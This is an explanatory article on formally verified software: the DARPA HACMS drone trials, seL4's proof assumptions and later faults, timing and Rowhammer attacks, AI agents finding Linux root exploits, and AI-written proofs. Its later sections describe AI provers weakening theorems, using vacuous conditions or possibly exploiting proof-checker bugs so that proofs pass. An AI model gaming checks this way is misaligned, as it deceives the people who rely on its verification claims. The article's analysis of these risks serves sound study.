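In the final assessment, the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in any of the formally verified components, but it found serious weaknesses elsewhere, according to Draper's final report. Draper still judged that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen even in systems already in service. DARPA goes further, writing that nobody has yet hacked the system successfully.

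Communications were the weakest area. For nearly every critical communications flaw in the original vehicles, the Red Team found a corresponding critical flaw in the final ones. DARPA had decided early in the program that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, so Draper did not regard the remaining flaws as a failure of the tools, but a real attacker could still target them.

In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine command, such as "turn left", and sends it again later. The message is still validly authenticated, so a component that checks only authentication will accept it, and the flaw can remain even when that check has been proved correct. Draper's researchers found a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software while studying the code to prepare for a formal analysis. They then showed that their tools could find it automatically.

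Other problems came from specifications that did not capture what people wanted. The Red Team got one aircraft to violate its geofence. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Proving that the software used this model correctly would not have prevented the crash.

Draper also found that non-expert engineers had misunderstood what some of the tools guaranteed and had built insecure systems as a result. This matters because the program hoped to hand its methods to ordinary engineers, although Boeing's work on Little Bird shows that such engineers could use the methods well with some support from the researchers.

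The builders' accounts mostly leave out these findings. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's praise at length and write that the team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the Red Team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any later test. These statements are hard to reconcile with the geofence violation and the communications flaws, unless they cover only attacks the program considered in scope.

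### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence from HACMS concerns isolation. The attackers started with administrator access to one part of the vehicle and the source code for the rest, an advantage few real attackers have. They still could not break out of the part they controlled, as one would expect from the seL4 proofs.

The proofs did not fully cover these aircraft, although DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside their partition. As of 2018, Klein and colleagues listed the full set of seL4 proofs only for a 32-bit Arm version of the kernel. For the variant with hardware support for virtual machines, which suits the quadcopter's Arm processor, they listed only a proof of functional correctness. Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which they listed no current proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the helicopter's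 isolation depended on a kernel closely related to the proved one. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument from the kernel's properties to the security of the whole vehicle was still informal.

There were few tests. Fisher and colleagues describe three cases in which the Red Team had up to six weeks and failed to break in remotely: the quadcopter after the first phase, and both aircraft after the second. If an equally skilled team has a probability p of breaking into such an aircraft in six weeks, and the three cases are independent, the probability of three failures is (1 − p)³. This is still about 5% when p is 63%, so the tests alone cannot rule out a fairly high chance of a successful attack. A hostile state could also spend years on an attack.

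HACMS also had no matched control. The researchers compared each vehicle with its earlier version, but they had changed many things at once. They had added encryption to a quadcopter that had none, divided the software into partitions, replaced C with a safer language and discarded old code. Encryption alone would have blocked some of the easiest attacks on the original quadcopter. The rebuilt quadcopter also withstood its first test without seL4. To measure what the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed a second team to rebuild the same vehicle on the same budget, using good conventional methods and an unverified kernel, and the same attackers to test both versions.

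Nearly all the published accounts come from DARPA or from people it paid. Draper was also under contract to DARPA, but its job was to find faults, and its report is the most informative about them. HACMS therefore gives good reason to believe that a small, carefully isolated core can contain an attacker who has taken over another part of a vehicle, but much weaker support for calling the vehicles unhackable.

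### Later military and automotive use

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to apply their methods to small ground robots, self-driving military trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some included working software. DARPA has since written that it applied the tools successfully to satellites and convoy trucks. In 2018, Congress directed the Defense Department to study the program's methods.

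DARPA followed HACMS with CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering), which tried to make the approach usable by ordinary systems engineers. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues) describes a design environment that brings formal methods into every level of a system's design, so that engineers can deal with security early. The environment keeps the central HACMS idea of building the system directly from a verified AADL model.

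The main addition is help with changing the design. According to *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022), the tools can automatically transform an architecture to counter a threat and generate high-assurance components from specifications. For example, an old program that cannot handle malformed messages might need a filter in front of it. If a tool adds the filter to the model and generates its code, the engineer has fewer chances to connect it wrongly. Old software can still run in a virtual machine, as it did on Little Bird. The automation could reduce the kind of misuse that Draper reported, but engineers still have to choose the right threats and specifications.

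The US Air Force is trying formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced the roughly 24-month project in June 2025. General Atomics, which makes the drone, typically faces 12 to 18 months of testing for a software upgrade to such an aircraft. The Air Force hopes to shorten that by checking more of the code during development. The project will also assess how much time, money and expertise the tools require, which HACMS did not set out to measure on an aircraft in regular service.

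The MQ-9 project is trying to verify existing code, which HACMS researchers Fisher and colleagues advised against. They reasoned that verifiers have to work out afterwards what the code was supposed to do, and that the original programmers did not write it with a proof in mind. The newer tools build models of a program's behaviour from the old source code and check those models. This should be cheaper than rewriting the software, but an engineer still has to decide whether the modelled behaviour is what the Air Force wants. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so success would not show that other aircraft will be as easy.

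seL4 has reached passenger cars as well. The Chinese manufacturer NIO uses it in SkyOS, its operating system for vehicles. A carmaker that adopts seL4 gets the bottom layer of the HACMS design, but its engineers still have to divide the car's software into components, limit the channels between them and secure the components that handle commands.

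## What the proofs assume, and the faults found outside them

Every theorem about seL4 depends on assumptions, such as correct hardware and boot code. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the real machine. Since 2024, developers have fixed several serious faults in seL4, all in places the proofs do not cover.

### What seL4's proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. The table shows the main ones and what a failure could mean for the drone with the compromised camera:

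| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory behave as the formal model describes | Any guarantee could fail. One changed bit in a page table might let the camera write to the flight controller's memory |
| The boot code (about 1,200 lines) leaves the kernel in a consistent state | The kernel might start with two overlapping objects, and the theorems would not apply to anything it did afterwards |
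| The assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm) enters and leaves the kernel correctly | The processor might return to the camera software while still in its privileged mode, giving the attacker the whole machine |
| The kernel keeps caches and stored address translations up to date | The camera might go on using memory that the kernel had taken away |
| Context switching gives each thread its own register values back | One component might read or change a value that belongs to another |
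| No device writes to memory by itself, or none does so harmfully | The camera hardware might overwrite the kernel |

Stored address translations are easy to get wrong. Looking up a page table for every memory access would be slow, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer. When the kernel takes a memory frame from the camera and gives it to the flight controller, it must also delete the old translation. If it doesn't, the page tables are correct and everything proved about them holds, but the camera can still write to the frame.

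The drone's designer must ensure that the assumption about devices holds. The Foundation writes that anyone who uses a device with direct memory access must verify its driver for the proof to carry over. Even a driver for a device without such access can halt the system on some processors by writing to a read-only device register.

The kernel also uses virtual memory for its own data, which could change how its reads and writes behave. The team listed the conditions under which this memory behaves normally and proved that the kernel meets them. But Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete, so this part of the argument depends more on human judgement than the rest.

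For the C code, at least, nobody can leave a gap in the proof by accident. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, explains that the team lists the kernel's entry points by hand. Isabelle then requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for every function that those entry points call. The unproved code is short enough for experts to review line by line, and the team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. On processors without the binary check described earlier, the compiler must also be assumed correct.

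### Faults found in seL4

Nobody has reported a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, but the seL4 project says it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could crash the whole system by asking the seL4 kernel to do cache maintenance on a memory frame that was no longer mapped into any address space, which the kernel did not check for. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated July 22, rates the fault critical and lists every earlier version as affected, including verified configurations. The proofs had assumed that cache maintenance worked. Functional correctness is supposed to rule out kernel crashes, so someone who had read only the main theorem would not have expected this one.

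A program needed broad authority over its own memory to cause the crash. Systems that let programs create their own threads and memory mappings were exposed. CAmkES does not give components that authority, and neither does Microkit, a simpler framework for systems with a fixed set of components. The fault also did not occur when seL4 ran in the processor's virtualisation mode, which the drone needs for Linux.

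The same release fixed a context-switching fault that also affected verified Arm configurations. The kernel did not preserve one register used by operating systems in virtual machines, so one of them could overwrite a value another was about to read. The Foundation rated this fault medium.

The most serious fault was in an unverified configuration for 64-bit x86 processors. It let an attacker who controlled both a virtual machine and its monitor run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The attacker in the drone example controls both, so on that configuration they could have reached the flight controller and the secret key, however carefully the designer had distributed the capabilities.

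Two earlier releases fixed other crashes in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash, present since version 4.0.0, that affected virtual machines on x86 processors. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a crash on multicore Arm systems caused by a null-pointer error, which the proofs rule out in verified code.

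Engineers found some of these faults while extending the proofs, so a faulty configuration often improves before anyone finishes its proof. Work on the mixed-criticality kernel uncovered several of the problems fixed in July 2026. Two people working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm independently noticed that the kernel could undo a virtual machine monitor's changes to timer registers.

### Audits of seL4 and Linux

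The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. Some issues were in unverified configurations and others in the unproved parts of verified ones. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them and recommends that users upgrade.

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger result for Linux. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one $1.2 million run, the company's AI agents found 948 flaws that let a user with limited access take full control of the machine. According to Leong (2026) in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, some agents picked out promising code, others looked for flaws in it, and others reproduced the flaws in isolated virtual machines, built working attacks and drafted repairs for people to review.

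According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), an older OpenAI model had found 166 such flaws in July. The newer model found 948 after three more months of repairs to Linux, so more probably remain.

The striking contrast with seL4 does not come from a controlled comparison. Different companies carried out the two audits, and nobody has shown that they used equally skilled models or spent similar amounts. OpenAI counted only flaws that its agents could exploit, whereas the seL4 announcement refers to issues in general. The seL4 audit also concentrated on code outside the proofs, so it did little to test the verified code.

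Linux also does more than seL4. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that Linux has 40 million lines, including drivers, file systems and network code that seL4 leaves to other programs. Anyone building a system on seL4 still has to supply that software, and it will have flaws. A flaw in a driver would give an attacker only that driver's capabilities, but that comes from the microkernel design as well as the proof.

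Counts of flaws also depend on the system's setup. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language report, covers 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities with confirmed exploits for gaining root access, but says only 21 of the attacks worked in the more restricted environment Google uses for a hacking contest.

Size explains much of the difference. OpenNET reports that the agents searched 2.8 million lines, which works out to about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines would contain about 3.4. If flaws were scattered at random, the probability of finding none in 10,000 lines would be e^−3.4, or about 3%. An equally thorough search of seL4's verified code that found nothing would be good evidence for the proof, but not overwhelming by itself. A fair experiment would run the same model, with the same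 budget, on seL4 and on an unverified microkernel of similar size.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through how long something takes.

Suppose the drone's encryption component looks up a table entry chosen by part of its key. The processor copies the entry into its cache, a small, fast memory, and discards other data to make room. The camera software can fill the cache with its own data, wait for the encryption component to run, and then time reading each piece back. A slow piece shows which part of the cache the encryption component used. If there are 16 possible parts, the camera software can extract four bits of the key using only the capabilities it has.

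The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in January 2018, made such leaks far more dangerous. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes a wrong guess in another program, making it briefly read a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache. Meltdown affected many Intel processors, where a program could use data from kernel memory before the processor enforced the ban on reading it. A kernel could therefore leak secrets even if its page tables were correct.

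These attacks read data but do not change it, so the integrity theorem still holds. But the drone's operator remains at risk, because an attacker who got the key off the drone could use it to send forged commands by radio.

Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms meant to close these channels. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the kernel must either give each component a separate part of any shared hardware state or reset that state before the next component runs. Large caches can be divided this way, but the small caches and branch predictors inside each processor core must be reset.

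Resetting can leak information because it takes longer when the previous component has left more to clean up. The kernel must therefore wait until the longest possible switching time has passed. If a switch can take from 5 to 20 microseconds, every switch must take 20. To choose that maximum safely, engineers need a worst-case timing analysis, which is still incomplete for seL4.

Hardware is the larger obstacle. The x86 and Arm processors tested in the early work on time protection had no instruction to reset some of their internal state, so no kernel could close every timing channel. Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that has the missing features, and seL4 has supported it since version 14.0.0. The group is still adding time protection to seL4's existing proofs. Even a finished proof would not help a drone with an ordinary commercial processor unless the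 manufacturer added similar features.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer threatens integrity as well as secrecy. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) reported such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. In 2015, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to alter page tables and take full control of a Linux machine.

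The drone's camera software could in principle change the flight controller's memory even if every line of seL4 followed its specification. The proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. Error-correcting memory and unused rows between different components' data both make this attack harder, but a designer has to test these defences on the actual chips.

### Several processor cores

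The verified seL4 kernel runs on one processor core. People use a multicore version, but the project still lists it as unverified. This is a serious restriction for autonomous vehicles, whose computers usually have several cores.

The existing proofs assume that nothing else accesses the kernel's data while the kernel runs, but with two cores, one can change a queue while the other is reading it. The multicore kernel uses a lock to prevent this, but engineers would have to prove that the lock works and account for any code that runs outside it. In July 2026, the developers fixed a fault involving this lock on x86 processors. If one core halted another while a thread on that core was entering the lock, the thread could resume at the wrong place in its program.

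A designer can instead run a separate copy of the single-core kernel on each core. seL4 14.0.0 added a way for such copies to signal each other on Arm. Each copy's proof assumes that nothing outside it interferes with its memory, so someone must show that the copies' memory never overlaps where it shouldn't. Even then, the theorems cover each kernel separately, not the system they form together.

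### Bugs in verified distributed systems

seL4 has an unusually expert team, so it may not be typical. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked at other projects in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, published in 2017. They chose three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

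None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects a verified program to the network, disk and operating system. In Verdi, for example, a message too large for the network interface could crash a server, and a badly timed crash while the server was saving its state could lose data. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could report success after the underlying solver had crashed.

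These were prototypes with few users, so 16 is a poor guide to how many bugs a mature verified system would contain. The bugs' locations are more informative, since CompCert's known bugs and the seL4 faults that affected verified configurations are also mostly at the edges. Fonseca and colleagues used this pattern to aim their tests only at the boundaries and the specifications. Their tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests that modest, well-aimed testing can remove much of the risk that a proof leaves.

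### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A program proved correct can still be useless if its specification is wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j, where "out" is the list the routine returns. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no pair of items in the wrong order, and a proof assistant will accept the proof. The programmer also needs to require that every value appears in the output as often as in the input.

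A contradictory assumption can cause the same problem. If the theorem is that the routine works whenever its input is both shorter than ten items and longer than twenty, no input meets the condition, so the theorem is true of any routine.

Real mistakes are harder to see. The IronFleet developers intended their system to carry out each client request exactly once, but Fonseca and colleagues found that the formal specification did not require this. A more serious omission affected Wi-Fi. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted WPA2 connection keeps its key secret. Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which weakened the encryption enough to expose some traffic. Their attack did not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and the mathematical model did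 not cover when a device should install it.

seL4 has a milder version of this gap. Sison points out that what developers would expect from reading the kernel's manual is not quite what anyone has proved. A programmer who calls the function that waits for a signal expects to get the signal and to find everything else as it was. To prove this, one has to cover the call that starts the wait, the later call from another program that ends it, and any sequence of kernel activity in between. Sison's group has almost finished such proofs for a few cases. In 2025, the developers also changed a call that sets a thread's scheduling parameters, because its checks had been more lenient than the manual described.

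Engineers can check a specification by testing the behaviour it describes, by proving further properties of it, or by breaking the program on purpose to see whether the proof fails. If someone deletes the code that prevents duplicate requests and the proof still passes, the specification allows duplicate requests.

### Two older objections

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification could not work as mathematics does. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, and they find mistakes along the way. Nobody would give proofs about programs this attention, they argued, because those proofs are long and dull. They also argued that the specification of a real program would be nearly as complicated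 as the program, and that even a small change to the program might require a new proof.

Proof assistants answer the first part of this objection well. Nobody needs to read the seL4 proof to check it, because Isabelle checks every step. Isabelle could have a bug, but its designers kept the part that must be correct small, and a separate program can recheck the proofs. The Foundation considers the proof's assumptions about hardware and low-level code much more likely to cause problems than the checker. People can therefore focus on the specification and the list of assumptions, which have been public since 2014.

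The point about specifications has held up better, since even seL4's specification is long and hard to read. The July 2026 crash also shows that an assumption can stay on a public list for years before anyone notices that the code it concerns is faulty. De Millo and colleagues were also right that changes required a lot of work, at least while people had to write all the proofs by hand.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in his 1988 article *Program Verification*. He argued that a proof can show what a program does on an abstract machine, because definitions fix the effect of each instruction, but only observation can support a claim about what a physical computer does. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will behave on a real machine. Many computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise.

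Fetzer was right about the logic, as Rowhammer illustrates, and the Foundation itself concedes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". But the calculations behind a bridge also depend on an assumption, that the steel is as strong as its supplier says. Engineers do the calculations anyway and test samples of the steel. A proof about a kernel lets them work the same way, by testing a processor against its formal model instead of trying to test every input to every program it will run.

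## The cost of proof, and proofs written by AI

Few programs have proofs like seL4's because, until recently, experts had to write them by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how. Proofs are also rare, Kleppmann argues, because bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and much of the cost of bugs falls on users instead of developers. In 2026, AI systems began to write very large quantities of proofs about real software. This makes proofs cheaper, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

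### What seL4 cost

Accounts of seL4 put its cost at 11, 20 or 25 person-years. The figures agree once one knows what each counts:

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 11 | The functional-correctness proof alone |
| 20 | The proof, plus frameworks and tools that other projects can reuse |
| 25 | All of this, plus the kernel's design, documentation and programming |

Heiser uses the lowest figure, Kleppmann the middle one and Trustworthy Systems the highest. Trustworthy Systems also estimates that the team could repeat the whole job in less than 10 person-years, since the original effort included a lot of new research and tools.

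The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long in 2009, or about 3,500 printed pages. All the seL4 proofs together came to around 500,000 lines in 2015 and are now well over a million. The later totals include the security theorems and versions for other processors, so they do not measure what it took to prove the C code correct once.

The 2009 proof has about 23 lines for every line of C. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight for CompCert. Part of the difference probably comes from the language, because Leroy's team wrote most of the compiler in Rocq itself and did not have to reason about C pointers.

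Conventional methods for highly secure software are expensive too. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. For seL4's 8,700 lines, that would be $8.7 million. The verified kernel took 25 person-years, so it was cheaper unless a person-year cost more than about $350,000, and it came with a proof. Even so, Heiser thinks only software as widely reusable as a kernel can justify so much effort.

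### Why large programs cost so much more

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a program with twice as much specified behaviour takes about four times the work to verify. The likely reason, which Cock and colleagues suspected in the seL4 proof, is that every operation has to preserve every invariant. With n operations and n invariants, there are n² combinations to check.

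If a specification of size n takes n² units of work, one of size 10 takes 100. Splitting it into five independent modules of size 2 reduces the work to 5 × 2² = 20 units. In general, k equal modules take k × (n/k)² = n²/k units, or 1/k of the original work.

Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because modules that work together need extra specifications of what each expects from the others. If these increase each module's size from 2 to 3, the five modules cost 5 × 3² = 45. If the size reaches about 4.5, the saving disappears.

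A microkernel is especially hard to split into modules. Its designers have already moved out everything they could separate, and the remaining functions depend heavily on each other. To delete a thread, for example, the kernel must remove it from the scheduler's queue, cancel any message it was waiting to send and update the capability derivation tree. If engineers put the scheduler and the message code in separate modules, they would have to specify nearly everything that one can do to the other.

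The same rule shows why nobody tries to verify a whole car this way. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, verifying 100 million lines would take nearly 1.5 billion person-years, based on seL4's 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. The square rule surely fails long before that size, since no car's software is completely interdependent, but the figure shows how much the feasibility of verification depends on dividing the system into parts.

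The programs that run on a microkernel are much easier to divide. LionsOS, an open-source operating system built on seL4 at Heiser's university, consists of separate components, most under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Because seL4 prevents other components from touching the driver's memory, a proof about the driver needs no invariants about those components. Heiser reports that early trials with automated verification tools suggest it is feasible to verify such components one at a time. By the square rule, verifying 20 components of 500 lines would take a twentieth of the effort of verifying one program of 10,000 lines.

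### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof covers one version of a program. When developers change the code, some steps of the proof stop working and somebody has to repair them, which can take years if the change is large. Proofcraft describes the verified mixed-criticality kernel as "years in the making" because it changed so much of the code and the interface.

To run seL4 on a new circuit board, engineers specify the board's processor, its devices and where those devices appear in memory. According to Gerwin Klein's account, published by the seL4 Summit (2025), these settings used to be so entangled with the proofs that even a simple change required a verification expert. As a result, the proofs held for only five of the 29 platforms seL4 ran on.

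In 2024, DARPA started a program called PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods. Proofcraft's part was to make the proofs independent of each board's details. For example, a proof might rely on a timer being at one particular address. Proof engineers can replace it with a proof that holds for any address outside the kernel's own memory. A program then only has to check that the timer's address on a new board meets this condition.

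Within a year, the share of Arm platforms with verified versions of seL4 rose from 13% to 90%, or from about 3 to 20 of the 22 platforms. Engineers also added one new platform without help from proof experts. By April 2026, Proofcraft was reporting full coverage. A drone maker therefore no longer has to choose between the most suitable board and one for which the proofs hold. Which theorems apply to a board still depends on the processor family and the kernel version.

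PROVERS researchers are also working on the programs that run on top of the kernel. Their tool HAMR writes the contracts from a system's architecture model into the code of each component. Verus, an automated verifier for Rust code, can then check each component's code against its contract. HAMR also turns the contracts into tests, which are useful for components nobody has verified yet.

### How a language model and a proof checker work together

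Demand for proofs has grown along with the means of producing them. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people understand less about programs that AI agents write, so they need another reason to trust the code. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

A language model can develop a proof much as a person does, by trial and error with a proof assistant. Somebody first states the theorem, then the model proposes a series of steps and the proof assistant checks them. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message and whatever is still unproved, and the model tries again. Nonsensical steps along the way don't matter, because the proof assistant accepts only a complete and valid proof.

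The earlier routine averages two 32-bit numbers by computing a + (b − a)/2, which is correct if a ≤ b. A model might try to prove it correct without that condition. If a = 3 and b = 1, the average is 2, but b − a wraps round to 2³² − 2 and the routine returns 2³¹ + 2. The theorem is false and has no valid proof, so the checker will reject every attempt, however many the model makes.

Suppose the model changes the theorem to "if *a* ≤ *b*, the result is at least *a* and at most *b*". The theorem is true and the checker accepts the proof, but a routine that always returned *a* would also satisfy the theorem. The checker only tests whether the proof matches the statement, so only a person who wanted an average would notice that the statement is too weak.

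Users can also cheat, because proof assistants let them leave a step unfinished or add an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Reviewers have to check for both. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs in Lean. People now ask whether an AI system might have exploited a bug in Lean's own checker. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it unlikely that anyone would prove a false theorem about a compiler by accident. That is less reassuring when a system makes millions of attempts and its training rewards any proof that passes.

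### From single theorems to whole programs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a person to manage the project.

Researchers have also used the seL4 proofs to test AutoReal-Prover, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers without sending its code to anyone else. They trained the model on the reasoning behind proof steps and gave it relevant context from the seL4 project. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof, compared with 27.06% for earlier attempts. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

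People had already stated the theorems and arranged them so that each was provable, so these results do not mean that the model could have done half of the original work. Most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof went into invariants, and finding the right ones is harder than proving them.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about 123 existing libraries. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library comes with small test programs that feed the inputs to chosen functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs about the compiled code.

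EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a simple property: the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved this at 239 test entry points for every input under 64 megabytes. An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

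The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take 10,000 person-years to write at the seL4 team's rate of about 18,000 lines per person-year. People would have written much shorter proofs, so AI saved less work than this, but no team of experts would have attempted the job.

OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of library bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser. Many successful attacks exploit faulty parsers, so a proof that a parser cannot be made to overwrite memory is valuable even if it doesn't show that the parser's output is correct.

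That last limit matters because a library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass. The proofs also leave out functions that the test programs never call, and they apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If the drone's maker compiled libexpat for an Arm processor, the proofs would not cover the compiled code. In a separate experiment, Claude proved that Linux's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, which is a stronger result.

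Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler, use CompCert or check the binary separately. They also work for any programming language. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program, including the standard C library, as it runs on Linux. AI models worked on the project, guided by human experts.

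### The Signal proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the software library that carries out the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The proofs, presented in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), cover more than the absence of crashes. They connect the protocol's security to libsignal's unmodified code, down to the machine instructions for 64-bit Arm processors.

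AlphaProof Code separates the specification from the proof. One AI agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help. Lean's checker compares each proof with the approved specification, so an agent that is stuck cannot weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove.

The theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the way the two phones keep changing their keys afterwards. The handshake's secrets stay confidential, and each phone can authenticate the other. Forward secrecy prevents someone who steals the current keys from reading earlier messages, and post-compromise security means the conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

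According to the paper, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The 26,000 lines that are trusted without proof matter more to a reviewer. They contain the specifications and the processor model, and are over five times the length of seL4's abstract specification in 2009. Other projects can reuse the processor model and test it against real chips, but people still have to read the specifications.

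EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal.

Nevertheless, this is the kind of proof that the HACMS vehicles lacked for their communications. Proofs that reach from the protocol to the machine code also leave less room for gaps like the one in the WPA2 proof. A drone maker would still need to specify its own protocol, including the requirement that a recorded "turn left" command not work if replayed.

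### What "verified" now covers

People could describe all of these programs as "formally verified", but the term means something different in each case:

| | seL4 | OSS-Fuzz libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main property | The code does only what its specification allows | The program ends normally, without a crash or memory error | Secrecy and authentication, including recovery after a theft of keys |
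| What the proofs cover | Most of the kernel | 239 test entry points | A test program for one-to-one messages |
| Processor | Several families, with different theorems | RISC-V | 64-bit Arm |
| Who wrote the proofs | People | Claude | AlphaProof Code |

Keles objects that people can no longer tell what "formally verified" covers. Others can reproduce a reported bug, but a proof makes a claim about every possible input, and its value depends on definitions and models that few people can check. Readers used to give seL4 and CompCert the benefit of the doubt because nobody would have spent years proving a trivial theorem. Other researchers had also reviewed these systems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far beyond what the same community can review.

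There is good evidence that AI systems write poor specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude produced essentially the textbook description of Etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

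In another example, the researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the statement into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's condition is impossible and the theorem is easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus report that this happened with every specially trained translator in the study, and most often with those that were best at translating correct statements.

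Using a second AI system as a reviewer helps only partly. In one study, AI-written specifications for Verus accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed about a quarter of these failures.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider these solvable engineering problems. Engineers can translate a program with a tool that follows fixed rules instead of asking a language model to describe it. Correcting a mistake in a rule then repairs every translation that uses it. Engineers can also run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Even an unreliable formal model can help find bugs, since people can confirm each one in the real code. An Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize one of the company's programs got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts.

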